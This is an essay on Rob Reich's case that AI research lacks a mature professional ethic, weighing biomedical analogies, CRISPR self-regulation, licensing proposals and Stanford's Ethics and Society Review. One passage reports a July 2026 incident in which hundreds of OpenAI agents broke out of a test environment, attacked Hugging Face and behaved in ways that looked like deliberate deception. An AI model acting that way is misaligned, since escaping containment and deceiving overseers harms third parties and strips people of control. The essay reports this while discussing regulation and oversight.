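# Rob Reich on Professional Ethics for AI Researchers

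## Reich's claim that AI research lacks a mature professional ethic, and the rival views

Rob Reich is a political philosopher at Stanford University who argues that computer science, especially artificial intelligence (AI) research, lacks a mature professional ethics. Professional ethics here means the standards of behaviour that come with a role such as doctor or lawyer, as distinct from personal morality and law. Reich's curriculum vitae (2026) lists two decades of work, mostly on schooling and philanthropy, before *System Error* (2021), a book on the big technology companies that he wrote with the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and the social scientist Jeremy Weinstein. He was associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) from 2018 to 2023 and returned to the post in 2026. He took full-time leave in 2024-2025 to serve as a senior advisor to the US AI Safety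 Institute. Pinney (2026) reported in October 2026, in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*, that he would also advise California's governor. He is not Robert Reich, the former US labor secretary, who also teaches in the Bay Area.

Reich made most of his case in two talks and an interview in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT brought AI to the general public. A few of his comparisons are now out of date, though fewer than one might expect.

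### Three levels of ethics

In *Silicon vs Carbon*, the slides for a talk that May, Reich (2022) separates three levels of ethics. Personal ethics is about being a good person. Social and political ethics is about the rules and laws that let people cooperate, protect their rights and prevent harm. Professional ethics sits between them and covers the standards that go with a role.

Reich spends little time on personal ethics, which he calls "important, but not especially interesting". His examples are a pioneer of self-driving cars who stole trade secrets and the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and turned out to have doped. Nobody needs a philosopher to see what these men did wrong, since there is no good argument for cheating, lying or stealing. Some people will do it anyway, so Reich concludes that a society has to plan for moral imperfection. When he spoke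 to AI scientists at Stanford the same spring, according to The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’*, he told them he worried less about their individual moral compasses than about the field having almost no concepts or institutions to guide its research.

Reich's examples suggest a second reason to look beyond character, although he does not spell it out. An honest and kind programmer may still not know whether it is acceptable to collect a million photographs from the web without asking the people in them, and in 2022 the law mostly did not settle the question. A doctor with a comparable doubt can consult a code, a committee and past cases.

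*System Error* also describes what engineers learn to overlook when they adopt what Reich and his co-authors call the optimization mindset. The reasoning behind it moves in small, plausible steps: doing something efficiently is better than doing it inefficiently, doing it optimally is better still, everything is an optimization problem, and therefore efficiency is good in itself. Reich gives the example of Rob Rhinehart, co-founder of the meal-replacement company Soylent, who wondered why food was still so inefficient when other modern things were not.

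Reich finds three faults in the optimization mindset. People can optimize for a bad goal. They can choose a good goal but measure it poorly, because the goal itself isn't numerical. Or they can have several good goals that conflict, so optimizing for one sacrifices the others. His counterexamples are things that are slow on purpose, such as speed bumps, election results that officials withhold until the polls close, and a jury that takes its time. An engineer trained in this mindset can be scrupulous in private life and still never ask whether the goal was worth having. Reich wants professional ethics to fill that gap.

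### Biomedicine and computing side by side

Reich argues mainly by comparing biomedical research with computer science. For biomedical research, he lists the Hippocratic oath, professional licensing, ethics review by committee, strong regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and an established presence in universities and hospitals. For computer science, he lists a code of ethics, the lack of a review board for data science, and the lack of a single regulator.

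The code belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional associations in computing. Its principles include contributing to society and human well-being, avoiding harm, and being honest and trustworthy. *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) points out that the code is not an oath. But the Hippocratic oath is a weak basis for contrasting medicine with computing. Most medical schools no longer require graduates to recite it, D'Agostino notes, and it did not stop Nazi doctors from experimenting on prisoners or American researchers from withholding treatment from Black men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study.

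The American Medical Association's code is long and gives opinions on many practices and technologies. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt argues that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code is short and theoretical, with little specific guidance on behaviour. The ACM's most severe penalty for breaking the code is expulsion, and an expelled member can still work as a programmer. Mittelstadt also cites a 2018 study that found the code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students.

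Licensing, a legal requirement to qualify before practising, fits the comparison less neatly than Reich's slide suggests. Doctors need a licence to treat patients, but biologists don't need one to run a laboratory. Although the slide is headed biomedical research, the oath and the licence apply to clinical practice, and researchers are restrained mainly by the other items on the list.

In the Stanford HAI interview *Rob Reich* (2022), Reich imagines someone who gathers face images from the web to predict criminal tendencies. An institutional review board (IRB), which must approve research on human subjects before it begins, might have refused the project, but AI scientists do not typically have to face one. He also compares AI with drug development. Someone who invents a drug in a garage cannot simply try it on the neighbours, because the FDA has to approve the trial, whereas someone with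 an AI model can train it, deploy it and give it to others at will.

Medicine also has hospital ethics committees and bioethics as a field of scholarship, and Reich says AI has nothing with a comparable footprint. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disagreed. He told D'Agostino that many people had already made a career of keeping AI in line with society's values, with tremendous influence, and that the analogy with medicine was "too impoverished" to guide AI research. Roy is right that these people exist, but in 2022 they mostly lacked the standing of a hospital committee, which has a recognised place in the institution and to which colleagues have to bring hard cases.

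The entry on regulators needs an update because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report risk assessments to a state office, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). This is meaningful oversight, but far weaker than that of the FDA, which decides whether a drug trial may go ahead. A California Assembly analysis of the bill explains that it prescribes no particular standards, and that developers must say whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

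### Is the field simply young?

Reich attributes the difference to the field's age. Computer science began in the 1950s and 1960s, he told the Stanford HAI interviewer, and people with degrees in it became socially powerful only in the 2000s. He therefore compared AI science to "a late-stage teenager", newly aware of its powers but without the developed frontal cortex that would restrain it. He repeated the comparison to *Esquire*, adding that the researchers' sense of social responsibility was "not so great". Futurism liked the comparison but fairly objected that the people building AI are adults making conscious choices.

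Comparing the field to a teenager's brain has a deeper fault, because a brain matures by itself and medicine's ethics did not. Physicians had the Hippocratic oath for more than two thousand years before medicine reformed. *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, by the Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025), reports that in the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and trained surgeons who dropped an instrument would pick it up and carry on without sterilizing it again. Sharma credits the change to a flood of malpractice suits, which frightened physicians into campaigning for licences, longer training and stiffer entrance exams. Research ethics came later still, after worse abuses: the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed Tuskegee. Reich, who knows this history, calls it lamentable that reform so often takes a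 scandal and says he would rather AI scientists acted first. But if reform takes either a scandal or a deliberate effort, the field's youth does not really explain its immature ethics, and waiting will not fix them.

Reich's argument about company codes is stronger. Many AI companies have a code, but Reich thinks these codes "don't amount to much" until they become professional norms, meaning shared expectations across a field that its members enforce with sanctions such as refused publication or lost standing. If one firm declines to build something harmful and a competitor builds it the next month, the public is no better off. This argument depends on a competitor being able and willing to step in. There is nearly always one for a face-scanning tool, but if only two or three companies in the world could build a system, one company's restraint might matter more than Reich allows.

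Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in AI development*, describe the same problem from the employee's side. In their example, a developer discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it would make the product perform worse. If the developer reports this, management can ignore the complaint or threaten to find somebody else. Everyone would gain if all developers refused such work, but a developer who refuses alone loses the job. Companies face a similar dilemma with their rivals. Strümke and colleagues think the only stable solution starts with developers, because a company cannot do unethical work if it finds nobody willing to do it. This matches Reich's case for norms that cover a whole field, but they also conclude, as he does not, that AI development should become a single profession, with a mandatory licence for anyone who develops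 medium- or high-risk systems.

### Mittelstadt's four differences

Mittelstadt wrote three years before Reich's interview and had a different target, the ethical principles published for AI. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published such principles, and reviewers had noticed them converging on a set close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Many people welcomed this, but Mittelstadt argued that the principles work in medicine because of four supports, none of which AI development has.

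The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients may disagree about treatment, but both want the patient to get well, and the law formalizes this aim as a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. They work mostly for private companies, which owe their fiduciary duty to shareholders, and the people their systems affect may want something quite different from what the client wants. Mittelstadt argues that this makes ethical decisions competitive rather than cooperative.

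Medicine also has a centuries-old tradition of debating what makes a good doctor and revising its standards after scandals. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such tradition. A surgeon's mistake can usually be traced to the surgeon, but AI developers seldom see the people they harm, and they work in large teams where often no single person understands the whole system. Reich thinks these conditions would make it hard for them to develop a similar tradition quickly.

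His third difference concerns the methods for turning principles into practice. Reasonable people interpret "fairness" and "dignity" in incompatible ways. Before such a principle can guide a design, someone must turn it into a norm for that kind of product, then into a requirement for the particular product. Each step needs its own justification, so people who agree on the principle may still disagree on the requirement. Medicine has boards, committees and precedents to guide these steps. The methods available for technology had mostly been tried in universities, without the pressure of commercial deadlines.

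Finally, doctors are accountable for negligence, since they can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence to practise. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

The closest Reich comes to a reply is a caveat in the Stanford HAI interview, where he says he does not believe medicine's norms can be exported "wholesale" to AI. The norms he suggests are therefore specific to AI. Developers should find out how a model may harm marginalized groups before they release it, get consent before scraping personal data, and accept limits on facial recognition in public places. This addresses the content of the norms, but Mittelstadt's complaint is about the supports behind them, which norms written for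 AI need as much as borrowed ones do.

Still, Reich and Mittelstadt disagree less than they seem to. Reich wants review boards, audits, outside regulation and pressure from eminent scientists, rather than another list of principles. These measures are attempts to build the second, third and fourth of the supports that Mittelstadt says are missing. Mittelstadt doesn't rule out building them, but he thinks they are unlikely to appear soon.

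Reich has a better answer than his caveat to the objection that AI research has no equivalent of the patient, though he does not use it. His main example comes from research, where geneticists agreed not to edit human embryos. A research scientist is not the subject's doctor. Experiments aim at knowledge, which may not benefit the subject, and that conflict of interest is a large part of why IRBs exist. So biomedical research built strong ethical institutions without the shared aim that Mittelstadt finds in clinical medicine.

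This answer is only partial, because many AI scientists work for companies. Sharma cites a count of 32 significant machine-learning systems produced by industry in 2022, compared with three by academia. A geneticist at a university depends on journals, grants and the good opinion of colleagues, whereas an engineer at an AI company depends on a manager. Mittelstadt concludes that AI ethics should shift its attention from the conduct of individual professionals to that of the organisations they work for, since developers "will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them". This is his most serious challenge to Reich, and Reich does not refute it in the interview.

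### Sharma's licences

To address the same difficulty, Sharma proposes using the law to change engineers' bargaining position. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence, preferably a federal one. A board of practitioners and members of the public would define the profession and set detailed technical and ethical standards. She calls the ACM Code "threadbare" by comparison. Engineers who fell below the board's standards could face malpractice suits, and a disciplinary tribunal could fine them, suspend them or end their careers.

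Besides punishing misconduct, licensing would help engineers refuse unsafe orders. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients a day if the result would be malpractice, and a licensed engineer could likewise refuse an order to skip safety tests. The employer could not get round this by hiring someone more pliable, since the replacement would hold the same licence and run the same risk. Licensing would thus reverse the developer's dilemma described by Strümke and colleagues, by penalising the developer who complies rather than the one who refuses. Sharma also wants whoever signs off an AI product to be answerable for all of it. The engineering profession's conduct committee applied the same rule after walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981 and killed 114 people, holding that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for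 every part of it.

The standard objection to licensing is that professions use it to keep competitors out. Sharma concedes much of this. Nearly a third of American workers need a licence, and cosmetologists must on average train for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that even the harshest critics accept licensing where the work takes great expertise, customers cannot judge its quality and mistakes affect the rest of society. A harder problem is that AI may not have standards solid enough to base licences on. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who favours treating software engineers as professionals, doubts that AI engineers are ready for it, because the field is new and has no consensus. Sharma answers that this is the reason to begin. Medicine's history gives her some support, because its lawsuits and licences came before much of the science. Mittelstadt,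 too, would license developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with tools such as facial recognition for the police.

A licence would add what Reich's proposals most obviously lack, a penalty that reaches people who never submit a paper to a journal. Curiously, he lists licensing among biomedicine's strengths yet leaves it out of his recommendations for AI. But the licence would miss many of the people he is talking about, because Sharma exempts research laboratories and open-source communities. Sharma argues that a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The scientist who publishes a model for spotting criminals by their faces would therefore need no licence and face no tribunal. The exemption is also hard to apply to a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, because such a model tends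 to begin as research and end as a product with few changes of staff.

David Evan Harris, a policy advisor, mentioned Sharma's proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. Sharma thanks Harris in the article, so his mention is modest evidence of wider support.

All three writers accept that publishing a code changes little without further support, but they disagree about what that support must be. Much of the dispute depends on factual questions: whether AI researchers can enforce limits on their peers when no law requires them to, whether ethics review changes the research that goes through it, and whether teaching ethics to computer scientists changes what they later do at work.

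## Whether AI researchers can hold one another to limits, as gene-editing scientists tried to do

Reich's main evidence that scientists can restrain one another is the history of CRISPR. The biochemist Jennifer Doudna and her colleagues announced CRISPR-Cas9 in 2012. It uses a protein found in bacteria to edit an organism's DNA quickly and cheaply, as Stanford HAI's *CRISPR, AI, and the Ethics of Scientific Discovery* (2019) explains. Doctors can use it on a patient's own cells, for instance to treat sickle cell anaemia, but it also makes it possible to edit the germline, which means changing eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations inherit.

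### The story as Reich tells it

In his June 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, Reich begins with Jennifer Doudna, a gene-editing scientist who woke from a nightmare one night asking herself what would happen if Hitler had the technology. She decided that biomedical researchers had to limit its use and helped convene them and their professional societies, which adopted a moratorium on germline editing. A few years later a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, edited human embryos anyway. Reich says other scientists immediately ostracized him. Every professional meeting disinvited him, no journal would publish his articles, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him.

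Reich had told the same story to AI scientists at Stanford that spring. According to The Bulwark's account of the talk, the journals had agreed not to publish anyone who broke the rule, and scientific bodies had promised to bar violators from their conferences.

Reich thinks AI researchers could copy this sequence. The most prominent scientists speak first, because the rest of the field listens to them. Professional societies then agree on a limit simple enough that anyone can tell when somebody has crossed it. Editors and conference organisers then enforce the limit, since they control publication and access to colleagues, which an academic can hardly do without. Nobody has to wait for a legislature, and the limit applies wherever a scientist works.

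### What the 2015 summit agreed

Doudna's own recollection is less dramatic. In April 2026 she said that a paper on CRISPR-edited monkeys had alarmed her, according to the Berggruen Institute's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026). She saw no technical reason why someone who could edit a monkey embryo and bring it to birth could not do the same with a human one. Her account is compatible with the nightmare, and either way she began by gathering other scientists.

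Their discussions led to an international summit in Washington in December 2015, convened by the American, British and Chinese science academies. Its main conclusion was that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was broad social agreement that the use was appropriate. Even then, clinical use should go ahead only under regulatory oversight. The organising committee added that no proposed use met these conditions, and that the field should revisit the question regularly. David Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge, two biologists who helped to organise the summits, quote the main conclusion in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (eds. Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025).

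Whether the statement was a moratorium depends on how much the word implies. Like a moratorium, it was an instruction for everyone to hold off. But it came from the organising committee of one conference, and its main conclusion includes no penalty and nothing for a journal or society to enforce.

The summit's conclusion was also narrower than the rule in The Bulwark's account, "no experimentation on human embryos", because it concerned clinical use. A scientist who edited embryos in a dish and never started a pregnancy would have broken the rule The Bulwark described but not the summit's.

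Reich's version also omits that many countries already had legislative or regulatory bans on germline modification, as the 2015 statement noted. The scientists were adding a professional norm to a patchwork of laws, whereas Reich wants AI researchers to build norms where there is hardly any law.

### Who punished He Jiankui

The organisers of the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, had invited He Jiankui to speak. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge say the committee did not know about his experiment when it sent the invitation. They learned of it on arriving in Hong Kong, when the twin girls were about a month old. He had edited the embryos' CCR5 gene, which codes for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

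A few committee members questioned him privately and concluded that he had acted irresponsibly, but the committee kept him on the programme in the interest of scientific openness. He spoke to about 400 attendees and nearly 100 reporters and photographers, while more than a million people watched online. Reich is therefore wrong to say that every professional meeting turned him away, at least in the case of the meeting that mattered most. As soon as the talk ended, Baltimore called the experiment irresponsible and criticised its lack of transparency. He then said, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

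Other scientists publicly condemned He Jiankui and, if Reich is right about what followed, excluded him from journals and later meetings. The Chinese state imposed the heaviest penalties. Doudna says the government closed his laboratory, cancelled his funding and jailed him, and she credits this response, rather than anything her colleagues did, with making clear that nobody should follow him.

Reich mentions the prison sentence, but only as a postscript ("in fact") to a story about peers. Doudna's account suggests it was more important to that story. A scientist considering a similar experiment in 2019 would have risked both his reputation and his liberty, and it is hard to believe that he would have worried more about his reputation.

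### Deterring and punishing

The 2015 statement did not deter the one scientist known to have tested it. Peers can punish only what they find out about, and Baltimore and Lovell-Badge admit that they cannot monitor research worldwide. A scientist who works in secret and hopes that success will win people over has little to fear from a conference statement until it is too late to prevent the work.

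The statement was more useful afterwards. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge call it a guidepost because it let the committee judge the experiment within days against conditions published three years earlier. Without it, the scientists in Hong Kong would have had to argue in public about whether He had done anything wrong.

In 2025 Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts at heritable editing, but they were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". They are right to be cautious, because He Jiankui's imprisonment, national bans and the risk of harming a child also discourage such attempts, and a single case gives no way to separate their effects from the norm's.

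The limit on heritable editing has lasted for more than a decade, though its terms have shifted, and it remains a provisional judgement that could loosen if the safety problems were solved. The 2018 summit again called clinical use irresponsible, but its organisers also said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials, including enforceable standards of professional behaviour. The 2023 summit found heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and said the necessary governance and safety standards were not in place. In 2026 Doudna said that a family with a genetic disease might have a case for a one-time correction, but that scientists do not understand how the technology works in embryos well enough to justify the risk.

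A different criticism concerns who sets the limits. For *How Scientists Produce Institutions*, Molina (2021) followed genome-editing scientists from 2015 to 2019 and interviewed more than 60 researchers and regulators. He concludes that the scientists resisted regulatory bodies, co-opted bioethicists and carefully defined the scope of their own self-governance, which left patients, disability advocates and civil society groups with little part in the process. If he is right, the process did not meet the summit's second condition, broad social agreement. The same could easily happen in AI, where the eminent scientists whom Reich wants to speak first often have a financial interest in which limits are chosen.

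Germline editing was also unusually easy to limit, for two reasons. A birth either has or has not happened, so there is little room to argue about whether someone broke the limit. Most geneticists also gave up very little, because they could still edit the cells of living patients, an area where companies were already developing treatments. AI researchers would likewise give up little under a norm against predicting crime from faces, since few of them want to do it. A norm against making general models more capable would require a far greater sacrifice, because it would restrict the main business of the leading companies.

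### Has AI research cast anyone out?

Reich likes to ask whether anyone can name an AI scientist whom the field has cast out because of a model. "In my experience, almost no one can," he told Stanford HAI. He again used the example of the model that predicts criminality from faces, which he compared to phrenology. He thought its maker would face no professional consequences.

Researchers had protested against something very similar. In 2020 a group at Harrisburg University announced software that it said could tell from a photograph of a face whether someone was a criminal. More than a thousand people signed an open letter asking Springer Nature not to publish a paper on the software, and the publisher replied that it had already rejected it. In June 2022, the month of Reich's interview, hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, a language model that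 a YouTuber had trained on an abusive message board and then used to post there. By then Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the model, had blocked downloads.

Neither protest refutes Reich, because both letters attacked a piece of work rather than trying to end its makers' careers. But they show that AI researchers were willing to condemn one another in public. What the letters achieved is less clear, because Springer's decision and Hugging Face's block both came first. The GPT-4chan case also points to hosting platforms as enforcers, which Reich's story lacks. A model's maker may not care about journals but still needs somewhere to host the model, and a platform can act within days.

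Reich's question is also a weaker criticism of AI researchers than it sounds. He Jiankui broke a limit that an international committee had published three years earlier. AI had no comparable statement in 2022, so a researcher could hardly have become notorious for violating one. The lack of outcasts is evidence that the field had not agreed on its limits, which was Reich's complaint, but it is little evidence of whether researchers would enforce a limit once they had one.

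Reich praised a blog post in which members of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed a review board to set norms for releasing foundation models responsibly. The board would have been a first step toward such limits. It could set expectations before a model's release, whereas an open letter responds to a model that people can already copy, and nobody can recall every copy. But the board would depend on developers choosing to follow its norms, and those with the most to lose would have the strongest reason to stay away. Four years later, Reich was still complaining that almost nobody outside the companies oversees their models.

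### Limits inside competing companies

The main objection to Reich's plan is that journals and conferences have little power over the companies that build the most powerful systems. A company can sell a product without publishing its results. Competition makes restraint even harder. When Reich joined a September 2026 panel on whether AI could be slowed down, Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* described a race among developers, and between the United States and China, that makes a simple pause increasingly difficult to imagine.

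In October 2026, AI founders and investors in San Francisco welcomed President Trump's calls for the industry to police itself, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). In 2022, Reich had wanted scientists at different companies to restrain one another, rather than each firm to supervise itself.

On 9 November 2026 Reich interviewed Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who had tried to protest from inside. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and posted a widely read criticism of both companies. He accused them of moving too fast towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human intervention, and said this was raising the risk of human extinction. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that about 200 people attended the interview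 at Stanford.

Coxon told Reich that the leading companies want to go as fast as possible because of their financial incentives. He alleged that they talk about slowing down only to placate their employees and avoid a mass exodus. This is one former employee's view of the companies' motives, but if the companies do fear an exodus, researchers who left together could escape the dilemma that Strümke and colleagues describe. Coxon's own resignation left him feeling that he was "still shouting into the wind".

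Coxon also did not ask his peers to shun colleagues, as geneticists are said to have shunned He Jiankui. When Reich asked what career advice he would give students, Coxon said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before self-improving AI took over the work. It is hard to imagine Doudna advising a young biologist to spend a year in He's laboratory. Joining AI companies therefore does not carry the stigma that Reich's mechanism needs, even among critics who think the work could end in human extinction.

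Coxon instead wants governments to monitor AI chips and allow no more than 5% of AI computation to go to training new models, perhaps under an international agency. He thought protesting against companies was less effective than organising nationally, though he called political activism "kind of cringe". When Reich asked whether he would prefer to have a benevolent technocrat solve all the problems, Coxon said that ideally he would.

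### Reich on norms and law, 2022 to 2026

By the time of that conversation, Reich was helping a government write rules for AI, which seems to reverse his earlier position. In the spring of 2022, according to The Bulwark, he argued that government regulation was premature because nobody had yet done the ethical thinking needed to know what the rules should be. He also expected the law to arrive long after powerful tools were in wide use. Until then, he thought, AI developers had to learn to police themselves.

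In an interview that June, however, he told Stanford HAI that responsible AI also needed "external regulation", with auditing agencies and civil society groups holding companies to account. He wanted the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to examine AI hiring tools. When the interviewer asked whether developers should be required to audit their systems for bias and other dangers, he answered "Of course" and compared the audits to the environmental surveys that precede large building projects.

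The word "premature" is a reporter's paraphrase, and the talk was about foundation models, which were new and poorly understood. Hiring discrimination, by contrast, was already illegal, and an agency already existed to pursue it. Reich could consistently think it was too early to write a law for foundation models and that applying existing laws to hiring software was overdue.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom named Reich as one of four experts to advise on California's AI safety rules. Reich said he was joining to help "establish robust frameworks of independent assessment and oversight", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). He told Pinney that dangerous AI was no longer hypothetical, and that protecting people's security is one of the oldest purposes of government. He was thinking of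 an incident that July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On the Stanford panel he said the most worrying part of the incident was behaviour that looked like deliberate deception.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, says the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry. Johnson credits the expert panel with drawing up the recommendations,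 but the governor's office says a state agency developed the report in consultation with the panel, so Reich may not endorse every item.

He did endorse the general direction of Newsom's AI safety recommendations. He said that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models do, and that "it's time to govern this technology" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law, though Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

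In 2022 Reich thought regulation was premature, and in 2026 he thought it was overdue. His view of what AI needs changed mostly in emphasis. He already wanted outside audits in 2022, and independent assessment is much the same idea with state backing. His new position also fits the history of gene editing better than his old one did, since national bans supported the germline limit from the start and a prison sentence reinforced it after 2018.

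Law may produce a small version of the profession Reich wanted. In 2022 he hoped that technically skilled people would choose careers in auditing agencies, as some lawyers choose the Department of Justice over better-paid work at a corporate firm. California has since passed a law, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These professional standards have legal force, but they apply to the people who audit AI systems, not to those who build them.

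## Whether ethics review changes AI research

Reich thinks an IRB might have stopped the researcher who scrapes faces from the web to predict crime. He may be too hopeful, because the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) lists controversial AI studies that passed institutional ethics review, including image-recognition systems that claimed to identify criminality or homosexuality. IRBs would need to ask different questions as well as review more AI projects.

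### What an IRB may ask

Institutional review boards (IRBs) cover only research on human subjects, and much AI research never reaches one because it reuses data that somebody else collected for another purpose. An advisory committee at HHS, the US health department, gives the example of social media posts, which count as publicly available. Research on them is therefore often exempt, and the people who wrote them may never learn how researchers used them.

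When an IRB does review an AI project, it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", according to the main US regulation on human subjects research, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) quote in *ESR*. A committee reviewing the face study could ask how the researcher would store the photographs, but could not refuse the study on the grounds that a police force might later use the model to pick out suspects. Since May 2026 the University of Michigan has asked IRB applicants to identify the AI tools in their studies, but this does not change the federal limit on what an IRB can consider.

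A group at Stanford designed the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to get around this limit. It began with a rejected grant application, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*. In an email about the application, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, developed the remark into the ESR with Satz, the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus.

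Reich told Stanford HAI that the ESR was an example of AI scientists acting before a scandal forced them to. He was not one of the six people who wrote the 2021 paper describing and evaluating the ESR, but he had close ties to it. At the time, he was helping to run HAI, whose grants the ESR reviews, and he directed the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which helped set up the ESR, according to The Stanford Daily.

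### From a one-page statement to the money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has leverage over researchers because applicants to HAI's grant programmes cannot receive their funds until they complete the review. They attach a statement of about a page to the proposal. For each risk, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* suggests that they describe what could go wrong once the work leaves the laboratory, give a principle that researchers in their field should follow, and commit to something specific in their own design. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing it.

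HAI judges the proposals on their merits and forwards the ones it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one who knows the field and one with a different perspective, perhaps from anthropology, history or philosophy. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. Applicants see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some straight away and asks other applicants to respond.

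From that point the ESR's chairs handle the correspondence, so that panelists can stay anonymous and keep on good terms with their colleagues. Once the panel and chairs are satisfied, the ESR recommends that HAI release the money. If the researchers and the ESR cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

In one proposal that went through the whole exchange, faculty in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure people's stress at work with noninvasive sensors. They recognised in their statement that an oppressive employer or a repressive government could use the technology for surveillance, but said only that they would take privacy and users' control seriously. The panel asked which features of the design would do that. After meeting one of the chairs, the researchers explained how they would protect their data, but not what would happen once a company sold the sensors. They then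 promised to describe the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, and the ESR recommended the grant.

The promise was a small concession to a serious worry, because an employer could buy a version without the protections. Bernstein and colleagues hoped that, backed by Stanford's prestige, it would set norms for other developers, much as Reich wants eminent scientists to do. Another team's commitment affected its design more directly. When the panel asked whether the team's AI tutors would displace teachers, the team promised to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

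### The first-year evaluation

In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. The panel asked for further exchange on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several. Its value therefore depends on whether it changed the research that went ahead.

The review's written record gives the firmest evidence. Bernstein and colleagues coded the researchers' statements and the panel's comments on the 35 seed proposals. In 26 of the proposals, panelists raised a risk the researchers had not mentioned. Researchers worried most often about unrepresentative data, which they raised in 18 proposals. The panel most often raised harm to particular groups, such as a tool being too expensive or technical for poorer people to use. It raised such harms in 11 proposals, and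 researchers did so in seven. Both often mentioned dual use, the risk that somebody could use the technology to cause harm. The review did therefore present researchers with new risks, though they could read the comments without changing their projects.

The team surveyed the leaders of the seed projects about what they had done with the comments, and 23 of the 35 answered. In the survey, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their research, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. The published version of *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%, so the true share could be anywhere from well under half to about three quarters. The survey left out the six large projects, which had all gone through further exchange.

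Every respondent was willing to submit to the ESR again, but 37% of those who had passed without further exchange said they would do so only if HAI required it. All of those who had gone through an exchange would volunteer. Either the exchange persuaded them, or the panel had picked the projects that would benefit most from one.

Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest that definite changes were rarer than the 58% implies. Four named a concrete change they had made, including an engineer who was rebuilding a project on well-being in buildings to make privacy central. Six others expected the review to shape work that had barely begun, and the remaining six reported no change.

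All of this evidence comes from the researchers' own accounts. Bernstein and colleagues had outsiders conduct the interviews, but they acknowledge that they did not know how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied to the programme because it included the ESR. The study also had no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review, so some of the researchers who credited the ESR with a change might have made it anyway.

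### Five years of reviews

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Its team reported these figures in a response to the National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80% of the HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%, and privacy in 45%.

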